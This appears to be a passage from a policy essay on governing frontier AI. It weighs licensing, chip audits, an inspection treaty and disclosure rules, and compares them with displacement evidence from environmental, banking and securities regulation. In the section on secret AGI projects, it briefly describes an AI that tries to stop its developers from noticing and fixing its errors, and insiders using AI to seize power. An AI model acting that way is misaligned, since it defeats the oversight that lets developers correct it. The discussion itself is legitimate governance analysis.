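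Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rules backfire in every game where costs grow with the square of the investment, as they do here, and the firms would have invested in both performance and safety without a rule. This happens only when the required minimum is at or below the safety level the product would have reached anyway. It can happen when the rule targets both firms, but never when it targets the developer alone. Laufer and colleagues also find rules that benefit both firms across a broad class of games.

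In this model, a strong rule can be profitable for the firms it binds, in which case they have no reason to flee it. The model can't be used to predict how many firms would flee a strong rule, because its firms can drop out but can't move abroad or hide. The profit depends on customers paying for safety, as they may well do for a hospital's chatbot. An AI model that only speeds up its developer's research has no customers and no downstream specialist, so the gains in the last row of the table would not arise.

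### Licences, audits and access to chips

Few supporters of binding rules assume that everyone would obey them. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing scheme based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need authorisation before starting a training run above a large compute threshold. To get it, the developer would describe the model, give a timetable, forecast the model's abilities, and let officials check the developer's safety and security measures. Officials would monitor training and, while it was under way, list the requirements the model had to meet. The developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one, and could deploy it only after it passed.

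*Certified Safe* lists deployment without permission, including inside the company, among the main obstacles. A developer could train a model legally and let its staff use it before the tests were finished. That would still be better than a secret training run, because officials would know that the model existed and roughly what to expect of it. The proposal also calls for better tracking of compute and stronger protection for whistleblowers, who might be the only people able to report this kind of misuse.

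Belfield also proposes auditing the largest data centres. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how much the chips were used. They might also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time could be in use for an unreported training run. Physical inspections might follow, partly to check the chips for tampering.

Belfield would give developers a reason to accept this oversight by making access to the latest chips conditional on taking part. A company that refused could not build up enough chips for a frontier training run. He would treat countries the same way through a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could not import advanced chips unless a new international agency had certified its regulation.

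Conditions on access to chips can constrain a developer that never sells its model, unlike conditions on market access. But they do little to constrain a company that already owns enough chips or a country that makes its own. Belfield says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if more compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites.

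Abiri's evidence on American export controls is also discouraging. DeepSeek used chips affected by the controls to build a model comparable to one of OpenAI's best, and a study of thirty semiconductor companies found no sign that the controls had held back innovation. The study looked at chip companies, so it doesn't show how much frontier training the controls prevented. But countries that lose access to foreign chips have more reason to develop their own, and each one that succeeds makes future export controls less of a threat.

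### A treaty with inspections

Scher and colleagues accept much of the case against partial rules. They estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would eventually cover every country. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to halt progress towards superintelligence.

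The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, power consumption and tips from whistleblowers. Countries that refused to join would face export controls, and developers caught working towards superintelligence would face sanctions or, eventually, more forceful disruption.

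These limits are low. Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro took roughly 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost ten times the ban's threshold. Sixteen H100s, each running at 40 percent of its top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, would need about 48 years to repeat it.

Better algorithms would soon shrink that margin. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, developers could match V4-Pro without breaking the ban after about two years. After about three and a half years, they could do it by running sixteen chips for a year. Some advances also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7 by itself.

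The treaty would therefore also restrict research that advances general AI or makes the treaty harder to verify. Officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. These restrictions would close a gap in the treaty but could drive research out of sight, because researchers who now publish would have to stop or work in secret. Developing a new algorithm takes far less equipment than a frontier training run and is easier to hide.

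Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead and some useful AI, creates opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and could expose sensitive information to inspectors. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist. Even after the treaty came into force, they say, countries that stay outside it or covert projects backed by states within it could defeat it.

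A state that signs and then cheats is a harder problem than a company that wants to leave. The state needs no foreign customers, may already have the chips, and can use military secrecy to keep inspectors away. It could also be one of the governments running the inspections. The treaty allows the United States and China to check on each other independently, but how much that helps depends on whether they could detect a hidden training run. If they suspected one and couldn't stop it, their leaders might have to choose between letting it continue and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

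## The argument for disclosure before restriction

A treaty with inspections needs political will that does not yet exist, and a licensing scheme needs officials who know what to ask for. Some people who take the risks of AI seriously therefore want governments to start smaller, by requiring developers to disclose what they are doing. Lawmakers would decide about limits after seeing that information.

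Toner and Fist gave an early version of this view after running workshops with people from universities, companies and civil society. They thought it was too soon for licences or compulsory safety measures because nobody had mature methods for managing the risks, government agencies lacked expertise, and burdensome rules might drive developers to build systems outside their scope. They preferred a register of frontier models. Developers would tell a regulator how much compute a model needed, how they built it, how it performed in tests and how they managed its risks. Using, buying or selling an unregistered model would be illegal.

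They illustrated the danger of evasion with an example from banking. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many people split large payments into smaller ones to avoid the report. But that rule only requires disclosure. Disclosure duties can therefore be evaded too, so their details matter, especially what triggers them.

### A secret known to a few dozen people

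Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts and policy proposals. The project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) sets out his case against secrecy. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, and he thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train one before the end of the decade.

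He guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to extend that delay while the system automates their research and helps them build stronger systems. They will fear a public backlash, rivals who race harder, and enemies who might get the project slowed or shut down. If AI does much of the research, fewer people will need to know about new capabilities. These reasons for secrecy would exist even without strict regulation.

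Someone inside the project must still decide whether to trust the newest systems. Kokotajlo expects a few dozen staff to study the question, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials to decide which of the staff's concerns to act on. He expects the White House to be involved because telling the president protects the project. A president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would tend to see the whistleblower as a traitor. Officials would also hesitate to bring in many outside experts, since any of them might leak. Informing a few officials can therefore make a project harder for everyone else to see.

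A group that small will miss things. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, and did calculations before concluding it was safe. Kokotajlo expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. He most fears errors that the AI itself tries to stop its developers from noticing and fixing. One such error could be catastrophic if the AI is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their systems. Even if the AI does what its developers want, the few people in charge could use it to take over the government, or just ask it how to avoid a trial for earlier reckless decisions.

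The worry about power is the stronger of the two because it applies even if alignment turns out to be easy, and it doesn't require outsiders to be good at finding faults. An AI that could fool its developers might also fool outsiders, though many people trying different things would have a better chance of catching it. Kokotajlo also acknowledges that secrecy may be impossible, for instance if an AGI has to learn from millions of customers.

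### Why he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think that openness was bad for humanity because it would lead to an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power. He now thinks that rivals already race about as hard as they can, so announcements would not speed them up much. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public doesn't, just as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while it was hidden from Congress.

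He had also thought about openness too simply. At one extreme, a developer publishes a model's parameters and code, and at the other, only a few insiders know the model exists. In between, the public can know what the newest systems can do and scientists can study them, while terrorists still can't download them. He had also relied on getting well-meaning people to AGI first, but he now thinks that even they would be tempted to abuse so much power.

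The argument depends largely on whether rivals really can't move any faster. That is plausible for companies that already spend all they can raise, but news of a breakthrough may help them raise more, and they may learn from it which line of research to back. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his new view, and is even less confident in any particular policy.

### Scores, outside researchers and safety cases

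Kokotajlo would start by asking chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Voluntary commitments and then regulation would follow, with three kinds of public report designed so that no company could run a secret project without breaking the commitments or rules.

Once a company's models reached a certain score on agreed tests, it would keep a public table of the best results achieved by any of its models, released or unreleased. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model still in use inside the company, so that they could look for faults and work on alignment. It would also publish a documented argument that its systems will not cause a catastrophe, known as a safety case, and would keep it up to date and take public comments on it. Employees could criticise the safety case online without asking permission.

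All three measures target internal deployment. The table would reveal that a strong unreleased model existed, and the access would reveal how it behaved. Kokotajlo hopes for 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on safety. The headcount is consistent with that. If forty insiders do the work now, 10,000 outsiders would be 250 times as many people, though most would be part-time and would know less about the model. The proposal has large drawbacks. Companies would have to run and police a large service for models they did not want to show anyone, and Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner.

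He had already helped to write a much lighter set of proposals, TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), in October 2024. His co-author was Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had disagreed with him about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed that year. They agreed that a company should tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, but not how it achieved it. A government institute could make the announcement and withhold the company's name. Companies would also publish the goals and principles that they train a model to follow, so that outsiders could tell a fault from an intended behaviour. They would publish safety cases, with sensitive parts removed, without needing anyone's approval. Employees who reported extreme risks or violations of the law would have legal protection.

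These measures also cover models that the public can't use, and a company would have to do little beyond writing the documents and accepting some embarrassment. But outsiders would get much less, because they could read a safety case but couldn't check it by trying the model.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes rules that Anthropic itself would have to follow. They would cover only the largest developers, and the paper suggests cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Each developer would publish a plan for assessing and reducing severe risks, including chemical and biological weapons and misaligned AI, and would certify that it was following the plan. When it deployed a model, it would also publish a system card, which is a summary of its tests, their results and its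 safeguards. Both documents could leave out sensitive details.

The framework would add little burden for the leading companies, because Anthropic and its main rivals already published documents of this kind. It would mainly stop them from quietly giving up the practice as their models grew more powerful. It would also make it illegal for a company to lie about following its plan, so an employee who knew of a lie could report a clear violation under existing whistleblower laws.

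A system card is due at deployment. If deployment means release to customers, a developer that kept its best model for internal use would publish its general plan but nothing about the model itself. Disclosure timed this way would miss the secrecy that Kokotajlo describes.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose changing what brings a developer under the rules. They suggest, for example, covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

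Their main complaint is about compute thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved on its predecessors mainly through reinforcement learning and by working through a problem at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047. Training compute is also getting harder to count. By the estimates they cite, training after pretraining had grown to 10 to 20 percent of the total. Regulators would have to decide whether the total includes a failed run that engineers restart from a saved copy, and whether a cheaper model counts if its developer trained it using a better design discovered by a model above the threshold. Each answer gives companies another way to keep a model just below the threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond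 the Pretraining Frontier*, has much the same worry about rules tied to pretraining and also recommends more transparency.

A spending threshold gives developers much less incentive to scale back just to avoid regulation. A developer planning a run of 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP could trim it by 3 percent and avoid a duty that starts at 10^26. A developer that spends $3 billion a year on AI research would have to cut more than two-thirds of it to get below $1 billion, and once it is covered, the size of any one training run doesn't affect its duties. Only a company close to the spending threshold would still have an incentive to cut back.

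Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how disclosure might work, though they don't settle on a set of duties. A company would report at regular intervals, to the public or to the government, whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and what tests it had run. It would also report major decisions made between reports. The duty would apply regardless of when a model was finished or whether it was for sale, so it would cover internal deployment. It could also cover things that rules about models would not, such as how a company protects a valuable algorithm from theft. This would require a permanent reporting system in every covered company and officials who could understand the reports.

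A company might split its spending among several subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold. Courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, this would be easy to spot. Ball and Ramakrishnan have no good answer for a world in which cheap models become very dangerous. They think the largest developers would still need special rules then, but that everyone else would need different rules.

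### What to require and what to request

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately pace the automation of AI research. A month later, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) made 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They were unsure how serious the risks were, so they set five tests for any policy. It should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, be worthwhile even if the risks never materialize, avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage, and avoid creating a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

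The test about cautious developers addresses Karnofsky's fear of a law that works as an honour system. A disclosure duty on every large developer passes that test more easily than a pause in one country does.

The Institute for Progress proposes that some disclosure be voluntary and some compulsory. Companies and industry bodies would voluntarily publish what they know about how AI is improving, how well their models do AI research, and how much of their own AI research they have automated. This would include the gap between their internal and public models, how they divide their compute, and how often a person checks the work they give to AI. Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks, what goes wrong, and what behaviour they train their models to show, and would protect whistleblowers. Bills before Congress at the time covered most of the compulsory part. One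 would require companies to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

The compulsory part would narrow the route through internal deployment, and the voluntary part would help outsiders see a sudden acceleration coming. But the voluntary part conflicts with the test about cautious developers. If only the more open companies publish, they carry the whole burden, and their rivals benefit from the results without publishing their own. A legal duty would spread the burden evenly. The Institute replies that most frontier developers in America and China probably know the general technical facts already, so publishing them reveals little to rivals.

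Some companies volunteer more information than the law requires. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls transparency about risks and incidents "necessary, but not sufficient" and says the public should also understand how the most capable systems are developing inside companies. But a company can stop volunteering information when the news is bad. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of 2026, outside knowledge of automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy voluntary releases.

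### Showing everything

Kokotajlo has since moved well beyond his 2025 compromise. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan depends on a deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI and practise "total research transparency". Roughly, anyone could see what any AI researcher can see and run the same experiments. Model parameters and customer data would stay protected.

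The *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends total transparency over three alternatives: publishing research with redactions, keeping algorithms secret, and banning large-scale AI research. Total transparency would leave the public very well informed about safety cases but would give up on protecting algorithms from the most capable spies.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator at METR explains the appeal of total transparency. When METR's staff were preparing a public report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI, they could only ask questions that were obviously relevant to that risk, and could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of a door that might be unlocked. A disclosure law has a similar weakness,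 because lawmakers must decide in advance what developers have to report, and there may be dangers nobody has thought of.

The evaluator doesn't expect total transparency, which would wipe out some of the most valuable intellectual property in the world and give up much of America's lead over China. A more limited system of outside auditors, perhaps working inside the companies, is more likely. Developers would accept a light disclosure burden to avoid something worse, but total transparency is a heavy burden, and a company might well prefer a licence.

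### Rivals and spies

Competitors and hostile governments learn whatever the public learns. Kokotajlo replies that the most dangerous foreign governments will find out by spying anyway, and that a safety case contains little that would help anyone train a better model. He thinks project leaders will exaggerate the harm of openness. The Institute for Progress favors holding back details of new breakthroughs, especially ones that foreign companies don't know about.

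This argument works better for some disclosures than for others. A list of the principles that a model should follow is nearly useless to a competitor. A table of internal test results shows that the results are possible, though not how to get them. Giving 10,000 researchers access is the riskiest, because a rival could use the model's answers to train its own. The Institute itself wants the government to help companies prevent this kind of copying. The comparison with the Soviet Union also applies only to rivals with good spies. A smaller company without spies would learn a great deal from public reports, and it might be less careful than the company that published them.

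Disclosure also changes how rivals respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents a mathematical model of two companies whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. A company that stops first is betting that its rival is rational and will stop too when it hears the news. If news travels too slowly, the bet isn't worth making, and both may continue until the disaster happens.

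Faster news helps overall, but not steadily. Suppose two companies have agreed to stop early, but each is only moderately sure that the other is rational. With better monitoring, each loses less by carrying on until it sees the other stop, so a moderate improvement can break the agreement. A large enough improvement restores it, because each can then catch the other quickly. If trust is very low, they race to disaster anyway. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, concludes that any slowdown would need both shared information and tools for checking it. A disclosure duty could supply some of the information, but partial disclosure would not necessarily bring a proportionate benefit.

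The delay before outsiders hear about internal models also matters for agreements to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a longer delay makes it more tempting to break such an agreement, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 10 for each month its cheating goes unnoticed and loses 60 when its rival finds out and speeds up as well. With a three-month delay, it gains 30 and loses 60, so it ends up worse off. With a nine-month delay, it gains 90 and ends up better off. Kokotajlo guesses that the present delay is between three and nine months, so a rule that shortened it could make a later agreement much easier to keep.

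### A reason not to look

A developer that must report dangerous capabilities has a reason not to find any. Anthropic saw the same problem in its old safety policy. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn about this when they reject rules that apply only to models with dangerous properties. They point out that the public depends on the big developers to investigate their own models, and probably will for some time.

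Several of the proposals have this weakness to some degree. Under the 2024 measures, a company reports a capability on first observing it, so a company that tests less has less to report. Kokotajlo's table of results appears only after a company reaches a certain score, which it could delay by putting off the tests. Anthropic's ban on false statements punishes a company that lies about its compliance, but not one that follows a weak plan and learns little.

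The event that sets off a report largely determines how a developer could avoid making one:

| When a report is due | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|
| A model passes a compute threshold | Trim the training run or count it differently |
| A model shows a dangerous ability | Test late, test badly or don't test |
| The developer releases a model | Keep the model for internal use |
| A serious incident occurs | Monitor less, or call the incident minor |
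| A fixed date arrives, for any company above a spending line | Cut spending, or hide it in other companies |

Requiring reports on fixed dates is the best way to keep disclosure rules from discouraging tests. A company that must report every few months which tests it ran can't gain much by running none, because an empty report would be embarrassing and easy to notice. It could still choose easy tests, so someone competent has to read the reports and compare them with what other companies do.

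### Knowledge without the power to act

If nobody has to approve a safety case, even a terrible one can be legal. Kokotajlo concedes that under his proposals the same small group would still make the decisions. He hopes that outsiders would find faults the developer had missed, and that a wider range of people would join the debate about those decisions.

Disclosure can also make later rules better. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that if developers reported safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, policymakers could write more targeted rules and developers could better manage their own risks. Ball and Kokotajlo warned in TIME of the alternative, that a misinformed public could pass "clueless laws" or a government might fail to act when it should.

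This reply is convincing if legislatures have time to act. They often take years to pass a law, and automated AI research could change the situation in months. The Institute for Progress therefore wants the government to prepare its response in advance. It proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside the companies. The Center would also work out which levels of risk should lead companies to move people and compute from automated AI research to safety work or useful products.

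Without some preparation of this kind, the benefits of disclosure depend on embarrassment, pressure from customers and developers' own conscience. The break-even calculation assumed that a disclosure duty makes the work that complies with it 15 percent less risky, but the duty can't reduce risk if nobody acts on the reports.

### A reason to hide now

Many supporters of disclosure openly say that it could lead to more regulation. Anthropic calls its framework "a practical first step" and says the results could help policymakers decide whether to regulate further. Toner and Fist hoped that an office keeping a register of models could become a "seed crystal" for a larger regulator. These statements are public, and a developer that expects its reports to be used as evidence for a pause has a reason to hide its work before the pause begins.

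Low paperwork costs are a weaker reason to expect developers to accept a disclosure duty if their reports could lead to restrictions. Suppose that reporting costs a company $5 million, and that an honest report adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a pause that would cost it $2 billion. The expected cost of reporting is then $105 million, of which $100 million comes from the possible pause. Companies with the most alarming results would face the highest expected cost, and outsiders need those companies' reports most.

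Concealment would also cost the company about $200 million on average if there were a one-in-ten chance of exposure and exposure made the pause certain. Reporting would then be the better choice. These proposals therefore need whistleblower protections and penalties for false statements, which raise the cost of concealment without making disclosure more expensive. Such measures do much less about a project outside the country or one that the government has classified.

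Lawmakers could also reduce companies' fear of disclosure by promising that only specified findings will lead to restrictions, and that those restrictions will redirect a company's research without ruining its business. A company with nothing close to those findings could report freely. But a company that was getting close would know which test might trigger restrictions, and would have a reason not to run it.

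## What happened when other fields were regulated

Governments have not regulated frontier AI for long enough to know whether developers would leave, hide or comply. They have strictly regulated factories and banks for decades, and economists have measured how much of that work went elsewhere. The evidence on dangerous research and weapons is rougher, and some of it comes from defectors and accidents. In most of these cases, nearly all the activity stayed where it was. In a few, much of it moved, and in one, a government hid an entire weapons programme behind civilian laboratories.

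### Factories and clean-air rules

The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act require every American county to meet national limits on several pollutants. The Environmental Protection Agency checks each year which counties meet them. A polluting factory in a failing county must install expensive equipment, while the same factory in a passing county faces little regulation. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) used this difference to test whether the law drove companies abroad. It followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and compared companies in the same industry that had different shares of their plants in failing counties. Oil shocks and recessions hit a whole industry, so they could not explain differences between companies in the same industry.

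The law caused the average multinational to increase its foreign assets in polluting industries by 5.3 percent and its foreign output by 9 percent. But these companies owned far more at home than abroad. In the working-paper version, *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2006), Hanna calculates that the extra foreign assets equaled about 0.6 percent of what multinationals owned at home in the same industries. The displaced share is therefore much closer to 0.6 percent than to 5.3 percent.

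The companies that responded were mostly large, and they seem to have expanded plants they already had. Hanna found no sign that regulation led companies to start investing abroad or to enter more countries. The companies that responded didn't favour poor countries either, perhaps because weak environmental law is only one of the things a manufacturer looks for.

Hanna's estimate is probably too low. A company could also escape the regulation by building in a nearby county that met the standard, and her comparison leaves out such moves. She cites earlier research by Becker and Henderson, who found that companies did prefer those counties for new plants. The comparison also leaves out domestic companies that lost business to foreign ones.

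In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Levinson and Taylor looked for that lost business in trade figures. Between 1977 and 1986, the cost of controlling pollution roughly doubled as a share of value added in the average American manufacturing industry. They compared about 130 industries and found that those whose costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. For the average industry, the effect accounted for about 10 percent of the growth in trade with the two countries.

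Ten percent of the growth in trade is a much smaller share of production. By their estimates, pollution costs added $14 million a year to the average industry's net imports from Mexico and $79 million to those from Canada. Together, these equal 0.6 percent of the $15.6 billion in goods that the industry shipped each year. The match with Hanna's figure is partly luck, since she counted assets worldwide and they counted trade with two neighbours. But both estimates of the average effect are very small relative to the regulated activity, even though the methods were quite different.

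An average can hide large differences between industries. In the 20 industries where pollution costs rose most, those costs account for about half the growth in trade with Canada and about a quarter of the growth with Mexico, according to a simpler version of the estimate. Levinson and Taylor warn that a relationship fitted to average industries may not hold for extreme ones, so these figures are rough.

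They also explain why many earlier researchers found no effect. Data on trade with Mexico at a single point in time show no sign of displacement, because Mexico happened to be better at making relatively clean goods. The effect appears only when researchers follow the same industries over time as their costs change. A map of where AI companies train their models today would mislead in the same way, because the companies chose those places for many reasons unrelated to regulation.

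According to *Pollution Havens* (2022), several American studies agree that stricter environmental policy raises net imports, but they don't show how much foreign production or pollution grew, or where. The trade figures are therefore good evidence that customers switched suppliers, but weaker evidence that any factory moved.

### The European carbon market

Since 2005, many European power stations and factories have needed a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Politicians worried from the start about "carbon leakage", in which emissions fall in Europe and rise somewhere else. Economists usually express it as a rate, the rise elsewhere divided by the cut at home.

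Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, tested whether permit costs had changed trade, measured both in money and in the carbon emitted to make the goods, and found no evidence of leakage. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied multinationals because they could have shifted production most easily. They used regional emissions data from 2007 to 2014 for 1,122 companies, 261 of which owned plants that needed permits. The regulated companies did not shift their emissions out of Europe compared with the others, and the data rule out a leakage rate above 14 percent. The regulated companies also cut their emissions outside Europe, possibly because they used cleaner technology in all their plants once they had paid to develop it.

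A leakage rate is the share of an emissions cut that reappears elsewhere. It can be much larger than the displaced share, which is measured against everything the company originally emitted. Suppose permits lead a company to cut its European emissions by 10 percent, about what some of the same researchers found in a separate study of four countries. If 14 percent of that cut reappeared elsewhere, the displaced amount would be 1.4 percent of the company's original European emissions.

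These results don't apply very far to a strict rule. Permits were cheap for much of the period, and the European Commission gives many of them away to the industries most likely to leave. Free permits still covered nearly half the emissions of power stations and factories in the scheme in 2024. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues conclude only that "modest differences in carbon prices" don't cause leakage. In their theoretical model, a higher carbon price can at first reduce leakage, because it makes cleaner technology worth developing. If the price keeps rising, so much production leaves Europe that the technology is no longer worth the investment, and leakage returns. Extrapolating from mild rules could therefore get even the direction of a very strict rule's effect wrong.

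Some studies do find displacement. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, imported about 8 percent more carbon embodied in goods from countries without targets. Wang (2025) found that imports of carbon-intensive materials from large emerging economies grew faster after European carbon policy tightened unexpectedly. The effect peaked after two years and then faded.

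New investment seems to move more readily than existing production. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025) found in *Environmental policy and investment location* that companies with energy-intensive technology were more likely to put new capacity outside the carbon market. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues summarise a study of German companies, which found that the carbon market increased foreign investment mainly in a small group with relatively little heavy equipment to leave behind.

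*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies from around the world and found a similar split. Studies of what happened after carbon markets opened report that investment moved, both in Europe and in China's pilot schemes, but they disagree about trade in goods. This is less reassuring for AI than for steel, because a steelworks lasts for decades, whereas a frontier developer buys new chips every year or two and can reconsider each time where to put them.

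Predictions were more alarming than most of what followed. The forecasting models in the review put leakage at 27 percent on average, with estimates ranging from minus 8 to 90 percent. In a survey of about 800 European manufacturers, those in the carbon market were more likely than others to say that they might shrink their European operations in response to future carbon prices. Those prices had not yet taken effect, so the later results don't prove that anyone was bluffing, but answers like these are a poor guide to how many companies will leave.

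The forecasting models are more useful for estimating the effect of rules that cover more of the world. The predicted leakage rate falls by nearly 5 percentage points for each extra 10 percentage points of world emissions that a scheme covers. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joins Europe's effort. These results support the view, held by Bostrom and by Scher and colleagues, that a rule shared by the main rivals is much harder to escape than a national one. However, nobody has observed a change of coalition that large.

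### Mortgage lending

American banks faced tighter rules after the 2008 financial crisis, including requirements to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money. Shadow banks are lenders that don't take deposits, so many of these rules don't apply to them. Their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, according to *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018).

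Online lending was improving in the same years, so technology could have caused shadow banks' growth. Buchak and colleagues separated the two causes by studying four increases in regulatory burden, including the capital requirements and a wave of mortgage lawsuits, that hit banks harder in some places than in others. Banks cut lending where the burden was heavier, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. Using a model of the whole market, Buchak and colleagues attribute roughly 60 percent of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30 percent to technology.

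If shadow banks went from 25 to 50 percent of the market, to use round numbers for illustration, regulation would explain 15 of those 25 points. That is a fifth of the 75 percent that banks had at the start. A displaced share of 20 percent is more than thirty times what the pollution studies imply for the average industry. In the break-even calculation, with displaced work twice as risky as before, the limit was 13 percent for the disclosure duty and 29 percent for the strict rule. Displacement of 20 percent would therefore make the disclosure duty harmful, but not the strict rule.

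So much lending moved because shadow banks already existed and borrowers could get much the same mortgage from them. In a companion paper, *Bank Balance Sheet Capacity and the Limits of Shadow Banks* (2018), Buchak and colleagues found that shadow banks replaced banks mainly in loans that are easy to package and sell to investors. Shadow banks made far less progress with loans that a lender has to keep and fund itself, because they don't have deposits to fund them with. Their lack of this scarce resource kept part of the market with the regulated banks. Belfield's plan to make access to advanced chips conditional on oversight relies on the same mechanism.

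In a 2017 draft, Buchak and colleagues report that shadow banks made three-quarters of the loans to the most indebted borrowers. This fits the fear that risky work is the first to leave regulated firms, though those borrowers would have been risky for a bank too.

But the lending stayed visible. American law requires most mortgage lenders to report their loans, whether or not they are banks, so researchers could count how many loans had moved. The duty to disclose covered more lenders than the restrictions did. Lawmakers could write AI rules the same way, so that developers below the licensing threshold would still have to report what they were training.

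### Companies that stopped reporting to investors

None of these cases shows whether disclosure itself drives activity out of view. The closest test comes from American company law. Public companies must file regular accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made filing more expensive and made executives more personally responsible for what they filed.

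A company with fewer than 300 registered shareholders may legally stop filing accounts while its shares continue to trade in less regulated markets. Investors call this going dark. Such a company may have many more than 300 investors, because a broker holding shares for thousands of clients can count as one registered shareholder. *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) compares companies that went dark between 1998 and 2004 with companies that kept filing. It also distinguishes going dark from going private, in which shareholders are bought out and so no longer need the accounts.

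The number of companies going dark jumped after the Act, and Leuz and his co-authors attribute most of the jump to it. Many of these companies were small, struggling and unable to justify the cost of compliance. At others, where outside investors had little protection, there were signs that controlling insiders stopped filing to avoid scrutiny and keep the private benefits of control. Share prices fell sharply when companies announced that they were going dark.

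A rule that only requires disclosure can make activity less visible without moving or stopping it. The companies that went dark carried on in the same buildings with the same staff. But they were only a few hundred of the many thousands that filed, and most were minor. Frontier developers are large, and writing reports costs very little compared with what they spend on computing, so the most common reason for going dark hardly applies to them.

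The other reason does apply, since a large company can have as much to hide as a small one. It also supports the concern that the companies outsiders most need to hear from have the strongest reason to keep quiet. Investors punished companies that stayed silent by selling their shares. A privately owned AI company would escape some of that pressure, but it still has to raise money for data centres.

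The law was also easy for these companies to escape, because a company can influence how many registered shareholders it has. It would be harder to get below Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold.

### A pause on dangerous experiments

In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread among mammals. This is one of the closest equivalents to a pause on frontier AI training. The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten of them. In December 2017, the government ended the pause and introduced a review of each risky proposal.

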